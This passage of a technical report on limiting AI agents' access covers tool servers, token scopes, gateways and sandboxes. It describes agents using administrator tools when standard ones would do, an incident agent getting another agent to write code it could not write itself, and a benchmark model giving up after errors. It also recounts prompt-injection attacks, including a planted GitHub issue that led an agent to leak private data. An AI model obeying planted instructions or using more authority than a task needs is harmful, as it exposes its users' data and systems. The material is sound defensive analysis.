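### The agent that asked another agent

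Anthropic's incident-response agent, which investigates alerts with the three permissions described earlier, was a clear example of an agent acting under a service account. It could post in Slack, the company's chat system, but it could not edit or delete anything or change permissions. Before approving it, the worst outcome Clinton's team could construct was mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a channel that was already restricted.

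In November 2025 Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause of the fault before the responsible human arrived. It then asked another Claude agent on Slack, one that could write code, for a fix. That agent wrote and submitted the change, and a human reviewed it before it went into production. In Clinton's other account, the first agent asked the second to "push the fix", but a human still reviewed it before release.

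The incident agent was granted only three permissions, but it could also ask other agents to do things it couldn't do itself. A code-writing agent took requests in Slack, so permission to post there let the incident agent commission code changes. Clinton likewise concludes that an agent's boundary has to include its access to other agents.

The coding agent was a confused deputy by the definition used here, since it used its own authority on behalf of the incident agent, which lacked it. The outcome was useful, and Anthropic has made such requests a regular part of its incident work. But the safeguard was a limit on the coding agent, which could not release code without review. Without that limit, the incident agent could have changed production with the same three permissions.

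Clinton now thinks the worst case is a submitted code change that contains a line from the production logs. This seems optimistic. The team trusted the agent's logs because they were the company's own, but production logs often include text that outsiders typed into a product. An instruction injected into a log entry could reach the incident agent, which could then pass it to the coding agent as a request from a trusted colleague. The human reviewer would then have to spot a harmful change, which is harder than spotting a stray log line.

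As for P5, the company could trace what happened. The messages were in a channel that people read, and Clinton's team reconstructed the agent's reasoning from its logs. The reviewer could have stopped the change. But no person had asked for the change, so the trail of requests ended at an agent.

Surapani and colleagues hold that authority should only shrink as it passes from one party to the next. This works well for sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of its own job. The build agent might start one to search the logs, with permission to read them but no access to the repository. Token exchange can record the whole chain of actors by nesting one actor field inside another. Under the standard, however, recipients are to treat earlier actors as information only and base their access decisions on the subject and the current actor. The issuer therefore has to narrow the permissions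 each time it grants a token.

The same rule, applied strictly, would have prevented the fix in Anthropic's case, because the incident agent had no right to write code and so couldn't pass that right on. Human organizations are less strict. An operations engineer who can't edit a program may ask a developer to do it, and the developer decides whether the request makes sense. A company can treat agents the same way, provided that the agent receiving the request has its own authority to do the work and that someone judges the request as the developer would, which the human reviewer did at Anthropic.

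The receiving agent must also verify who is asking. Kasselman and colleagues describe agents that accept requests only with an access token, as any other protected service does. A Slack message carries no such token. Clinton recommends that agents coordinate in the channels people use, which keeps their requests visible. The receiving agent then needs a separate way to check what the sender may ask for.

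## How much a single permission covers

Premise P2 in the argument for limited access is that the access the company issues is close to what the task needs. When the company counts both the developer's rights and the agent's, the build-repair agent still has access to the logs and 50 repositories, but the repair needs only one repository. To match access more closely to the task, the company has to look at how much each permission covers, which is often hard to tell from its name. "Read the build logs" could mean the last 200 lines of one failed build or every log the company has ever kept.

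### Five levels of scope

A company can narrow an agent's scope at five levels.

| Level | What it settles | Broad setting | Setting that fits the build repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Which tools the model knows about | Every tool on the server | Read logs, read files, propose a change |
| Allowed calls | Whether a call goes ahead at this step | Any call at any time | Propose a change only once the build passes |
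| Arguments | What the call may contain | Any repository and file | The repository with the failing build |
| Returned data | How much comes back | Every log in full | The last 200 lines of the failed build's log |
| Sub-agents | What a helper receives | Everything the agent has | Reading the log, with no access to code |

Choosing which tools are visible to the model is easy, and showing fewer leaves more room in its input, because each tool's description uses some of that space. GitHub (2025) lets users pick individual tools on its own tool server, and found that loading three to ten of the most-used ones took up roughly 60% to 90% less of the input than loading the default set.

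Hiding a tool doesn't forbid the operation, though. If the agent can run shell commands, it can use the same token to send the same request without the tool server. Okta's *Scope-based tool loading* describes a server that, at startup, removes every tool whose scope the token lacks. The server separately returns an error if the agent attempts an action outside its scope.

Surapani and colleagues argue that a server should authorize each action when the agent calls the tool. The server can then consider the operation, its target, its arguments and the state of the session together. A credential issued at the start of the session can't reflect what the agent has read or done since.

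Arguments matter because tools are usually general. Most of the tools listed for GitHub's server accept the repository's owner and name as free text (GitHub, 2026). The tool that reads a file in the failing repository can therefore also read a file in the payroll repository. Limiting the agent to that one tool doesn't limit it to one repository, so the token or the server has to restrict which repositories the agent can access.

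GitHub's log tool can return just a set number of lines from the end of a log, and its commit tool can leave out the changed code. But the agent chooses these settings, so they save space without restraining a hijacked agent. Many lists stop at 100 results per page, but the agent can ask for the next page. An effective limit would have to add up what the agent has collected over many calls. In their review, Surapani and colleagues name such "aggregation bounds" as one of the two main unresolved gaps.

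Sub-agents can have separate memories and credentials, so one can easily end up with more access than its parent was meant to pass on. GitHub's server also has an optional tool that assigns an issue to Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, with custom instructions. This tool requires the same scope as reading a file, so an agent given that scope to read code could also start another agent that writes code.

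### What one GitHub token opens

GitHub offers two kinds of personal access token. The older "classic" kind has broad scopes, such as `repo`, which covers work in repositories. A fine-grained token can be limited to named repositories and particular permissions, such as reading files. Defra's *Official Technical Assessment*, written for UK government departments considering GitHub's tool server, calls for strict enforcement of fine-grained tokens.

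The `repo` scope is very coarse. According to GitHub's tool list, an agent needs it to look up the name of a release, and also to delete a file or merge a change. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) calculate that a classic token with this scope lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, on every repository the user can reach. To summarize one repository's open issues, the agent needs only two read-only tools on that repository.

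For the senior developer in the example, 40 tools and 50 repositories make about 2,000 tool-repository pairs. The summary needs two of them. The ratio shows how far a common credential can be from P2, though it doesn't measure risk.

Hiding tools does little to limit what an agent can do with this token. In January 2026 GitHub (2026) began automatically hiding tools that a classic token has no permission to use, but a token with `repo` can use nearly all the repository tools, so they remain visible. With a fine-grained token, the server shows every tool and GitHub refuses the calls that the token doesn't cover, so the agent can do less even though it sees more tools.

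Companies grant too many permissions even to programs whose needs they could work out in advance. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the scripts that run builds and similar jobs, which found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. A coding agent's needs vary from task to task, so companies are even more tempted to give it a broad token.

### The attack of May 2025

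Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that such a token could allow. Two researchers at the security company set up a demonstration GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. Playing the attacker, they filed an issue on the public repository, which anyone can do. They complained in it that the project's author deserved more recognition and asked for a chapter about the author based on all of the author's repositories.

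The account's owner then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository. The published text included the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

The attack was a demonstration with invented data, and it didn't depend on a software bug. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach private information because the server works through the user's own account. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

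Parkinson and colleagues conclude that a fine-grained token with read access to the one public repository would have prevented the leak. Limiting the token to read access, or limiting it to that repository, would have been enough to block the route the attack took.

| Token | Can it read the private repositories? | Can it open the public pull request? | Result of the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|
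| Classic, with `repo` | Yes | Yes | The agent publishes private data |
| Fine-grained, all repositories, read only | Yes | No | The agent collects the data but can't publish it on GitHub |
| Fine-grained, public repository, read and write | No | Yes | The attacker can get text posted, but none from the private repositories |
| Fine-grained, public repository, read only | No | No | The agent can neither collect nor publish the data |

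None of these tokens would have stopped the planted text from hijacking the agent. With read-only access to everything, the agent might still have leaked what it had read through a tool unrelated to GitHub, such as a web browser or an email account.

A permission narrow enough for one task may be too narrow for the next. A user who has just asked for a summary may want the agent to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and then to work on another repository. Invariant Labs considers token permissions too rigid for this and proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule its own product can enforce. The rule would have stopped the demonstrated leak, but it would also block the build repair if the fault turned out to be in a second repository. A rule that compares the repository named in each call also can't check calls to GitHub's code search, where the repository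 is an optional part of the search text.

GitHub has added several defenses since the attack. They would have helped to different degrees:

- GitHub (2025) introduced scanning in August 2025 that looks for exposed secrets in tool calls involving public repositories. It targets credentials such as tokens, so it would probably have let a salary and a moving plan through.
- In December 2025 GitHub began removing hidden text, such as invisible characters, from issues and pull requests by default. The planted issue used ordinary sentences that anyone could read.
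- The same release added an optional "lockdown mode", which withholds text in public repositories from people without push access, the right to change the code. This comes closest to stopping the attack, although GitHub's list of affected tools mentions reading an issue and not listing or searching issues.

Lockdown mode can also defeat the purpose of the task. Many bug reports on a public project come from people without push access, and a summary that omits them is of little use to maintainers. The check also depends on whose credentials it uses. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* records a 2026 flaw in shared servers, which ran every later user's lockdown check with the first user's credentials.

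The pattern has recurred in a newer product, GitHub's Agentic Workflows. In July 2026, when the product was in preview, Noma Security disclosed that an ordinary-looking public issue could make it leak private repository contents, according to mcp.directory's *GitLost*.

### Permissions that are dangerous together

The Invariant Labs attack used permissions to read private code, read public bug reports and open pull requests. Developers do all three every day, so a reviewer who considered each permission separately might reasonably approve them all.

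The danger came from combining private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called this combination "the lethal trifecta for prompt injection" in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a post about the attack. If the agent has no private data, an attacker has nothing to steal. If it never reads text from outsiders, an attacker has no easy way to hijack it. If it can't send anything out, the data stays where it is.

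Meta published a related design rule, the Agents Rule of Two, in October 2025. As Parkinson and colleagues apply it, an agent may have at most two of three things in one session: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change something or communicate externally. The third item includes changes, so it is broader than Willison's, which covers only leaks. An agent that reads strangers' bug reports and can delete a public repository still passes if it sees nothing sensitive, even though a hijacker could make it delete the repository. Parkinson and colleagues therefore also ban some single operations outright, including deleting a public repository.

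The rule is awkward for coding agents because the build repair seems to need all three. The logs may contain outsiders' text, the repository is private, and the agent has to change code. Whether the rule forbids the repair depends on how the company labels its permissions. In their worked example, Parkinson and colleagues count only writing to public repositories as a way for data to leave, so the rule would allow the repair. A hijacked agent then couldn't publish the company's code, but it could still propose a harmful change that reviewers would have to catch.

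Taking a permission away doesn't undo the combination either. Once an agent has read private code, the code is in the model's input even if the permission to read it ends a minute later. Parkinson and colleagues therefore keep the labels on the session after the permission ends. In their small simulation, which uses made-up settings, a hijacked agent reads private repositories and then asks to open a pull request on a public one. The issuer refuses. The agent asks again about 15 minutes after losing its read access, and the issuer refuses again because the session still counts as having seen sensitive data.

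This can also block legitimate work. Someone who wants an agent to copy a feature from a private repository to a public one would need an exception, or a trusted step that cleans the material before another session publishes it. The method can't follow data that one agent passes to an unrelated agent, so it would miss a request sent through a chat channel like the one at Anthropic. It also works only if the labels are right. If someone labels a tool as having no outside channel when it has one, the issuer will approve the combination it is meant to prevent.

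For P2, this means a company can't judge how closely permissions fit the task by checking them one at a time. Three permissions that each fit part of the task may together allow a leak that none allows alone.

### Whether agents choose the narrower tool

Broad permissions would matter less if agents reliably picked the least powerful tool that could do the job, at least when nobody had hijacked the agent. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do this, using the ToolPrivBench benchmark.

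Each of its 544 scenarios gives the model a task and six simulated tools. Three are standard, and three are riskier because they use more authority, reach more data or bypass a safeguard. Two language models and then human reviewers confirmed that all six can complete the task, so the model never needs a riskier tool. In one scenario, a user asks for a higher request limit on a service in a staging environment. The model can change the staging settings through a standard tool or use an administrator's override.

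The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, such as a brief service outage, and a repeat call succeeds. The riskier tools work on the first call. The model gets up to five turns, and the benchmark counts it as over-reaching if it uses a riskier tool while a standard one remains untried.

Six of the eleven models over-reached in more than 30% of scenarios. The worst were Qwen3-8B (64.9%) and Llama-3.1-8B (55.9%), both small models whose weights anyone can download. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were all below 10%.

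GPT-5.2 chose a riskier tool in 53 scenarios, 9.7% of the total, and more than 90% of those cases followed an error. It went straight to the riskier tool in only 5 scenarios, tried one standard tool first in 13, and tried two first in 35. Real services also have brief outages, so an agent that behaves well in a demonstration may choose an administrator's tool during an outage.

Ordinary safety training didn't solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests, one model's score for harmful behavior fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its over-reaching rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The tasks in ToolPrivBench are harmless, so there is no obvious reason that learning to refuse harmful requests would change how a model handles them.

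Training aimed at the problem worked better. Yang and colleagues showed models examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with standard tools. Qwen3-8B's rate of over-reaching fell to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests barely changed. But the training scenarios followed the same design as the test, so the improvement might be smaller elsewhere. Also, a company that buys access to a model usually can't retrain it this way.

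### Telling the agent how powerful each tool is

A company can more easily change what a model is told. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran all 544 scenarios on eight models in October 2026. Seven of the eight had also been in the original study. Each model worked under five conditions:

- the benchmark's default prompt;
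- an instruction to follow least privilege and retry at the same privilege level after a failure;
- a label on every tool giving its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10;
- the instruction and the labels together;
- an irrelevant label giving the tool's typical response time.

The irrelevant labels were a control for whether any extra text would change the models' choices. They didn't reduce over-reaching in any model, so the effect of the privilege labels came from their content.

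Privilege labels alone reduced over-reaching most in Qwen3.5-397B, by 19.3 percentage points. The table shows that model's results under all five conditions.

| What Qwen3.5-397B received | Used a riskier tool before trying every standard one | Used a riskier tool at any point | Finished without a riskier tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
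| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |
| Irrelevant labels | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |

The labels halved over-reaching as ToolPrivBench defines it but hardly changed how often the model finished safely. The model usually tried all three standard tools, got a temporary error from each and then used a riskier tool. The benchmark doesn't count this as over-reaching, even though calling any of the standard tools again would have worked. The original study's rates therefore understate how often models use more power than they need.

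Adding the instruction helped more, probably because it told the model to retry. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. With the default prompt, it tried one standard tool and then switched to a riskier one. With the labels, it tried all three standard tools first. With both the labels and the instruction, it called the first standard tool a second time and finished.

With both, one model's safe completion rate rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, the largest gain for any model, but it still used an unnecessarily powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios. Five of the eight models completed scenarios safely less than a third of the time, even under the best condition.

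An agent that rarely over-reaches isn't always showing good judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely over-reached, but it completed only 19.9% of tasks with the default prompt. It typically tried each standard tool once, reported the errors and stopped. A company might well prefer this to an agent that uses an administrator's override, but someone then has to finish the job. Labels also made Llama-3.1-8B over-reach less, but its completion rate fell from 82.0% to 45.2% because it often called tools that didn't exist.

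The labels in the study were also unusually good, because their costs separated standard from riskier tools in every scenario. In a smaller test on two models, replacing 30% of the costs with random numbers left most of the benefit intact. This suggests that some honest mistakes in labeling are tolerable, but also that a model will follow a wrong label. Attackers can tamper with tool descriptions, so Parkinson and colleagues want labels to come from a source that the agent's input can't alter.

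Both studies used simulated tools and scripted errors, and neither included the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models may choose better, as some of the larger models tested already did. But neither study tested hijacked agents, and an attacker who controls an agent will want the powerful tool.

In every ToolPrivBench scenario, the company could have prevented all use of the riskier tools by not offering them, and the agent could still have completed the task with the standard tools. Narrower tools are seldom guaranteed to be enough for a real task, so someone has to work out which permissions the task needs before withholding the rest.

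## Tool servers that offer each role its own tools

A tool server is a natural place to withhold permissions because it already lists its operations and can offer each caller a different subset. Companies usually choose the subset by role. An agent in a build-repair role might get tools for reading logs, reading files and proposing changes, while an agent that answers support tickets gets none of these. This satisfies premise P2, that access is close to what the task needs, only if the role fits the task well and the tool list actually limits what the agent can do.

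### One call from start to finish

The delivery company DoorDash runs a gateway, a single service in front of many tool servers that checks identity, applies policy and keeps the log. Kodwani and Vlasov (2026), in *How DoorDash Built a Centralized Gateway for AI Agent-Tool Access*, describe most of the path that a call takes through it. If the company in the running example had a similar gateway, the build-repair agent could read a log like this:

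1. The agent connects to the gateway and presents its token. The gateway identifies the agent and the developer it is working for.
2. The gateway looks up the agent's role in a registry of agents, servers, owners and policies.
3. The agent requests the list of tools. The gateway gathers the lists from the servers behind it, removes every tool outside the role and returns the rest.
4. The model picks the log-reading tool and fills in the build number. The gateway checks the agent's permission again, this time for this particular call.
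5. The gateway checks the arguments, for example that the build belongs to a repository the developer may read.
6. The gateway adds the credential that the log store requires and forwards the call. The agent never receives this credential.
7. The log comes back, and the gateway removes anything the agent shouldn't have, such as customers' email addresses.
8. The gateway records the agent, the developer, the tool, the decision and the size of the response.

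Uber does something close to checking arguments and trimming results, neither of which Kodwani and Vlasov describe. AAIF's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*, a summary of a talk by two Uber employees, explains that teams can set an argument in advance so that the model doesn't have to guess it. Uber presents this as a way to make agents more reliable, but it could also restrict the build agent to one repository if the company set the repository's name in advance. Uber's gateway also redacts sensitive data from results where necessary, according to *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026).

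Filtering the tool list by role takes deliberate work. Red Hat (2025) describes a gateway that returned every tool on every registered server to any agent that requested the list, regardless of what the agent's user was authorized to do. Red Hat's solution filters the list using a cryptographically verified header in the request.

For the credential added in step 6, DoorDash sometimes uses a token that the individual user has approved, which lets the outside system apply that user's own permissions as a second check. For other systems, the gateway holds one shared token for everyone, so more depends on its policy. A mistake in that policy could make the gateway a confused deputy, meaning it would use its own access to do something the user isn't allowed to do.

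### Hiding a tool, refusing it and not building it

Suppose the log server could also delete old logs. The company has three ways to keep the build agent from doing so.

| Method | If the agent calls the tool anyway | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tool from the list | The server deletes the log, unless it also checks the call | A hijacked agent learns the tool's name from public documentation |
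| Refuse the call | The server returns an error | Someone gets the policy wrong, or changes it later |
| Don't build the tool | Nothing happens, because the server has no code for deleting | Another tool turns out to be general enough to delete logs |

DoorDash both hides tools and refuses calls, and applies the same policy each time.

Clinton says administrators of Claude's enterprise products can remove individual operations from a connection, for the whole company or for one role. A role might be able to draft documents but not send them, or to read and search but not delete. Clinton advises companies worried about losing their production database to "remove the delete verb from the agent's world entirely". Clinton adds that an agent will never attempt an action that isn't in its tool list, which is true only of agents whose tools are all on such a list. Clinton acknowledges that an agent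 with access to an engineer's browser or command line could still delete a production resource.

Instead of leaving out a risky tool, a company can build a weaker one. Sierra, which makes AI agents for other companies, got an internal request for a tool to analyze how customers use a feature called journeys. According to persistent.info's *Sierra MCP Gateway Dev Diary*, the engineers built a tool that summarizes one customer's journeys at a time, rather than the obvious tool, which would have returned the full contents of any customer's journeys. A separate model first rephrases the agent's question to make sure that it is harmless and doesn't seek sensitive details. The agent then receives only the summary, not the original text.

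This fits better than hiding or refusing because the employee still gets an analysis. But it relies on the rewriting model to catch bad questions and on the summaries to leave out confidential details, and Sierra has published no tests of either.

### Separate servers or one gateway

A company could run a separate tool server for each role. If it has 6 roles that each need 12 systems, its engineers have to set up and maintain 72 connections. With a gateway, they need only 12 connections and 6 lists of tools. DoorDash built its gateway to avoid a similar problem, where every pairing of an agent and a tool would have its own login code, stored secrets and logs.

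Separate servers have a security advantage, though. The support role's server needs no credential for the build logs, so an attacker who breaks into that server can't use it to read the logs. A gateway holds or can obtain credentials for everything behind it, which makes it a much more valuable target. DoorDash reduces this risk by running internal and external traffic through separate gateways that share code. A company can also put one gateway in front of servers that each log in with their own narrow account, so a faulty gateway policy can expose only what those accounts permit.

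A gateway also has to be convenient. Kodwani and Vlasov warn that teams will connect directly to a server if the approved route is harder than copying a secret into an agent. Registering a new server at DoorDash takes minutes and doesn't require a ticket. But if adding tools is that easy, someone has to keep checking which tools have been added to each role.

### What companies have built

Sierra started its gateway with one service and one tool, which showed users their identity and access. Its engineers then added services week by week, and blocked or replaced tools they considered dangerous on outside servers. Sierra runs interactive work under the employee's identity and scheduled work under service accounts. Automations that handle customer data must declare in advance which customers' data and which tools they will use.

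Uber has more than 10,000 internal services, too many for engineers to write tools by hand. AAIF reports that a language model turns the services' existing interface definitions into tool descriptions, and each service's owners choose which tools to expose. Their choice matters more than it would on a handmade server, where a tool exists only because someone wrote it. The gateway also blocks writes to critical services. Its policies can depend on both the employee who started the work and every agent that passed it on, because the token records the whole chain.

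Stripe's *Minions*, an account of the payment company's coding agents, describes a central tool server that all of Stripe's agents share. Each agent gets a selected subset of the tools.

Microsoft lists approved tool servers in a catalog. Before a server is listed, its owners declare what it does, what data it touches, how callers log in and where it runs. Whenever an agent connects, Microsoft compares the server's tool descriptions with the approved ones and blocks the call if they have changed. Agents must get consent before they write, delete or change a configuration. Microsoft only "recommends" that remote servers sit behind its gateway, and it is still working toward complete logs and automatic detection of unknown servers.

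AWS lets a company treat agents and people differently even when they use the same role. Tool servers that AWS operates add a marker to every request they pass on, and callers can't forge it. A company can write a policy that refuses deletions when the marker is present, so a developer can still delete a file by hand but the agent can't do it through the tool server. A company that runs its own tool server has to add a similar label itself, and the label is only as trustworthy as the server's code. Neither the marker nor the label works when the agent bypasses the server and runs a command directly.

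The companies' published figures are mostly about use.

| Company | Figures | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| DoorDash | More than 200 servers, more than 30 agents and services, millions of calls a week | Use |
| Sierra | 45 services, 89% of employees | Use |
| Uber | 60,000 agent runs a week; 99% of token exchanges in under 40 milliseconds | Use and delay |
| Stripe | More than 400 tools | Size |
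| Microsoft | None | |

These figures show that a large company can send its agents' calls through a gateway that isn't too slow or annoying to use, but not that the gateway prevents harm. None of the companies reports how many calls it refused, how many tools a typical role has, or how incidents compared before and after it introduced the gateway. Microsoft writes that reviews are faster and that there are fewer unapproved servers, but gives no numbers for either.

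### Restricting the server itself

Many tool servers come from strangers, and on a laptop they usually run with the developer's permissions. Choosing tools by role doesn't stop a server's own code from reading the developer's private keys. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) tested restricting each server with a policy that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network, and a sandbox that blocks everything else. The user specifies details at startup, such as which folder the server may read.

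Writing such policies by hand takes time. Two of Bühler and colleagues' team each spent eight hours writing them for 24 servers, so the team had language models read the code and documentation of 296 popular servers. For each server, a smaller model drafted five policies and a larger one merged them into one. The team did this twice, using two vocabularies of permissions, for a total of $99.25, or about 17 cents per policy.

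The reported accuracy of 80.9% is based on the judgments of the servers' own developers. Bühler and colleagues sent policies to 96 projects, and 74% never replied. Seventeen accepted the policy as correct, four rejected it and four were still discussing it, so the figure is 17 out of 21. The developers who replied may also differ from those who didn't.

The researchers also compared 48 of the generated policies with their own handwritten ones. The two sets agreed on 787 of 816 judgments, or 96.4%, but many of those judgments were easy, such as whether a server needs the microphone. The number of policies that matched exactly, 28 of 48, is more informative. Of the 29 errors, 23 were permissions that the generated policy left out. The developers had reported no missing permissions, which suggests that they didn't check very closely. A missing permission is the safer kind of mistake, because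 the server fails visibly and someone adds the permission.

For the security test, Bühler and colleagues used 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. The sandbox could stop eight of the attacks, and some versions of a ninth that combined several methods. In one of the eight, a maps server secretly sent its requests to an attacker's address, which the sandbox could block because it allowed connections only to the real maps service. The researchers wrote the policies for ten of the 14 servers by hand, so the test is weak evidence of how well generated policies would work.

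The five attacks it missed either used access that the policy allowed or didn't target the computer's resources. A chat server was open to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into ordinary input, and the policy allowed database access because the server needed it to do its job. A time server's tool description contained instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different server, so the time server itself did nothing forbidden.

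The sandbox added less than half a second to a server's startup and under a millisecond to a typical operation. A language model takes far longer than that to respond, so the added delay is no reason to avoid the sandbox.

### How much access servers ask for

In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) scanned the code of 2,562 tool servers for functions that reach sensitive resources. They found network functions in 1,438 servers (56%), system functions such as starting other programs in 1,237 (48%), and file functions in 613 (24%). These figures show what servers can do, but not that any server has more access than it needs. A server that fetches web pages, for example, has to use the network.

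The numbers also depend on the method. According to the AgentBound policies, 74% of servers need to read files, about three times the share of servers in which Li and colleagues found any file functions. The AgentBound study covered only popular servers and used language models to judge what each one needs, while Li and colleagues matched patterns in the code and skipped outside components.

In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured excess access directly, but only for servers that connect to SQL databases (SQL is the standard language for reading and changing databases). They found 272 such servers among the 10,862 entries in two public collections and obtained the code of 254. They sorted database operations into reading, writing and administering, then compared the access requested in each server's setup instructions with the operations in its code.

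In 207 of the 254 servers (81.5%), the instructions called for a higher class of access than the code used. Forty-seven explicitly called for full administrator rights, and 31 of those contained only operations that read data or add new rows. One recommended an administrator account even though the server only read three tables. Forty-six servers, some of which may be among the 207, had working database passwords written into the code.

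The share of live servers with too much access may be lower, because a careful company can ignore the instructions and create a narrower account. Some servers also let the agent write its own queries, so their code doesn't show everything they might do. Even so, a company that follows the instructions will usually give the server more access than its tools appear to need.

### When the server's credential is broader than its tools

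Suppose a reporting server offers one tool, which runs read-only reports, but logs in to the database as an administrator. The role looks narrow in the tool list, but the database applies the administrator's permissions and will run any command the server sends.

Ma and colleagues demonstrated this with a similar server. Malicious text in the agent's input led the server to send a command that deleted a table of users' names and email addresses. The audit log recorded the deletion as a valid action by the authorized account.

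The simplest fix is to give each server its own database account with only the rights it needs. Ma and colleagues call this a strong baseline but note that many servers share accounts in practice. Their alternative, MAP, adds a check to the operating system of the machine that runs both the server and the database. MAP identifies the program sending each command, checks the command's first word and blocks the command if it exceeds that program's limit. The same attack failed under a read-only limit. MAP added 28 millionths of a second to an average query and reduced the number of queries the system could handle by 13.6%.

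MAP can only check messages in formats it recognizes, and it lets others through to the database. It also judges each command by its first word and treats unfamiliar words as administration, so a server with a read-only limit couldn't run a harmless query that begins with `WITH`, as many complex reports do. MAP is therefore more useful as a second barrier than as a substitute for a database account with narrow permissions.

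### A tool that accepts any query

Many tool servers for databases offer a tool that runs whatever SQL the agent writes. Developers like this tool because it can answer questions that nobody predicted. But if a role includes it, the database account's permissions set the real limits on what the agent can do, and the tool list shows almost nothing about them.

A read-only account prevents deletions but still lets the agent read every table the account covers. In the running example, an agent with a read-only account for the production database could copy all the customer records. The company could limit the account to certain tables, or to prepared views that leave out names and addresses. It could also replace the general tool with specific ones, such as a tool that counts failed payments by day. Specific tools are easier to review, but analysts would soon have questions that none of them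 could answer.

A general query tool is therefore reasonable when the account it uses can reach only data that everyone in the role may see. For more sensitive data, the company needs specific tools or a summary tool like Sierra's.

### An agent connected to several servers

A role at one server covers only part of what an agent can do when it uses several. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to systems that use the protocol, points out that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined abilities of every tool it has loaded. A build agent might read logs through one server, read private code through another and post to a channel shared with a supplier through a third. Each server's owner could approve the agent's access to that server without noticing that the combination is dangerous.

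A gateway lets reviewers see which tools are combined. DoorDash groups tools from several servers into bundles for particular kinds of work. Bundling doesn't prevent leaks by itself, but it lets a reviewer look for them in a single list of the bundle's tools.

Sierra's gateway also keeps track of what an agent has already seen. Its engineers worried that an agent might read one customer's internal procedures and copy them into another customer's system. The gateway therefore checks each tool's response to identify which customer the data concerns and how sensitive it is. Ordinary code lists the possible customers, a fast model narrows the list, and a slower model makes the final selection. If an agent tries to get sensitive data about a second customer in the same session, the gateway blocks the request. An employee can approve an exception, but only outside the agent's conversation.

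This works across services whose content has no labels of its own, such as chat messages and internal documents. According to the diary, the system sometimes blocks harmless requests, but the diary doesn't include rates for these errors or for missed customer data. The gateway can't detect what an agent does without going through it, and it would miss data that the agent saved in one session and opened in another.

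### A role that grows

Suppose the build-repair role starts with three tools. After a month someone adds code search, because some faults are in other repositories. Later the role gets a tool for restarting builds, and then one for deployment, because a few faults appear only after release. Each addition helps with a real task, but after a year any agent in the role can deploy to production, even if it is only fixing one line of configuration.

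AWS warns that developers often add an agent's permissions bit by bit without removing the unused ones, and *MCP-38* describes the same pattern in tool servers. Neither measures it. Sierra's experience suggests that it happens because people have a strong reason to add tools and no comparable reason to remove them. The company argues that an automation covering only 80% of a workflow delivers none of the value. In July 2026, people outside the gateway team made nearly two-thirds of the changes to the gateway's code, usually to add a tool they needed.

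The closest measurement is of a different kind of software, serverless applications, which consist of small functions that a cloud provider runs on demand. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 of them. Developers had granted these applications 538,390 permissions, but the applications needed only 1,896, or about one in 284. Fewer than half of the applications had any excess, and much of it came from broad entries that grant everything matching a pattern. In applications with one policy for all their functions, 74% of the permissions were unnecessary, compared with 41% in those with a policy for each function. Only 52 applications had a policy for each function, and their developers may simply have been more careful. The study also doesn't show how the excess built up over time.

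A gateway's log can help a company decide which tools to remove from each role, because it shows which ones the role's agents use. AWS recommends quarterly reviews. However, some tools are meant for rare emergencies and will look unused for months. Keeping them available also carries risk, since an attacker could do serious damage with a deployment tool that an agent needs only twice a year.

The company could split the role instead, with one role for repairing builds and another for deploying. In DoorDash's example, a single developer bundle includes tools for code, tickets, logs and documentation, and possibly deployment. Splitting such a role would fit each new role's tools more closely to its work, but every new role needs an owner, a list of tools and regular reviews. If the company kept splitting, it would eventually need a role for every task, and nobody could write all of those in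 advance.

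## Fitting access to the task and asking for more

A company can't write a role for every task in advance, but it may not have to, because software can read an agent's task and choose the permissions just before the agent starts. Whether access is close to what the task needs (premise P2) then depends on how often the software chooses correctly and on what the agent can do when it lacks a permission it needs.

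### Why people have roles

Companies grant permissions by role because fitting an employee's permissions to each task takes somebody's time. A developer who looks into six small problems in a day would have to file six requests, and some would take longer to approve than the problems would take to fix. Roles avoid these requests, but they leave a lot of access unused. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis of several cloud platforms, in which people and programs used only 1% of the permissions they held.

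With an agent, choosing permissions for each task is much cheaper, because software can do it in a fraction of a second.

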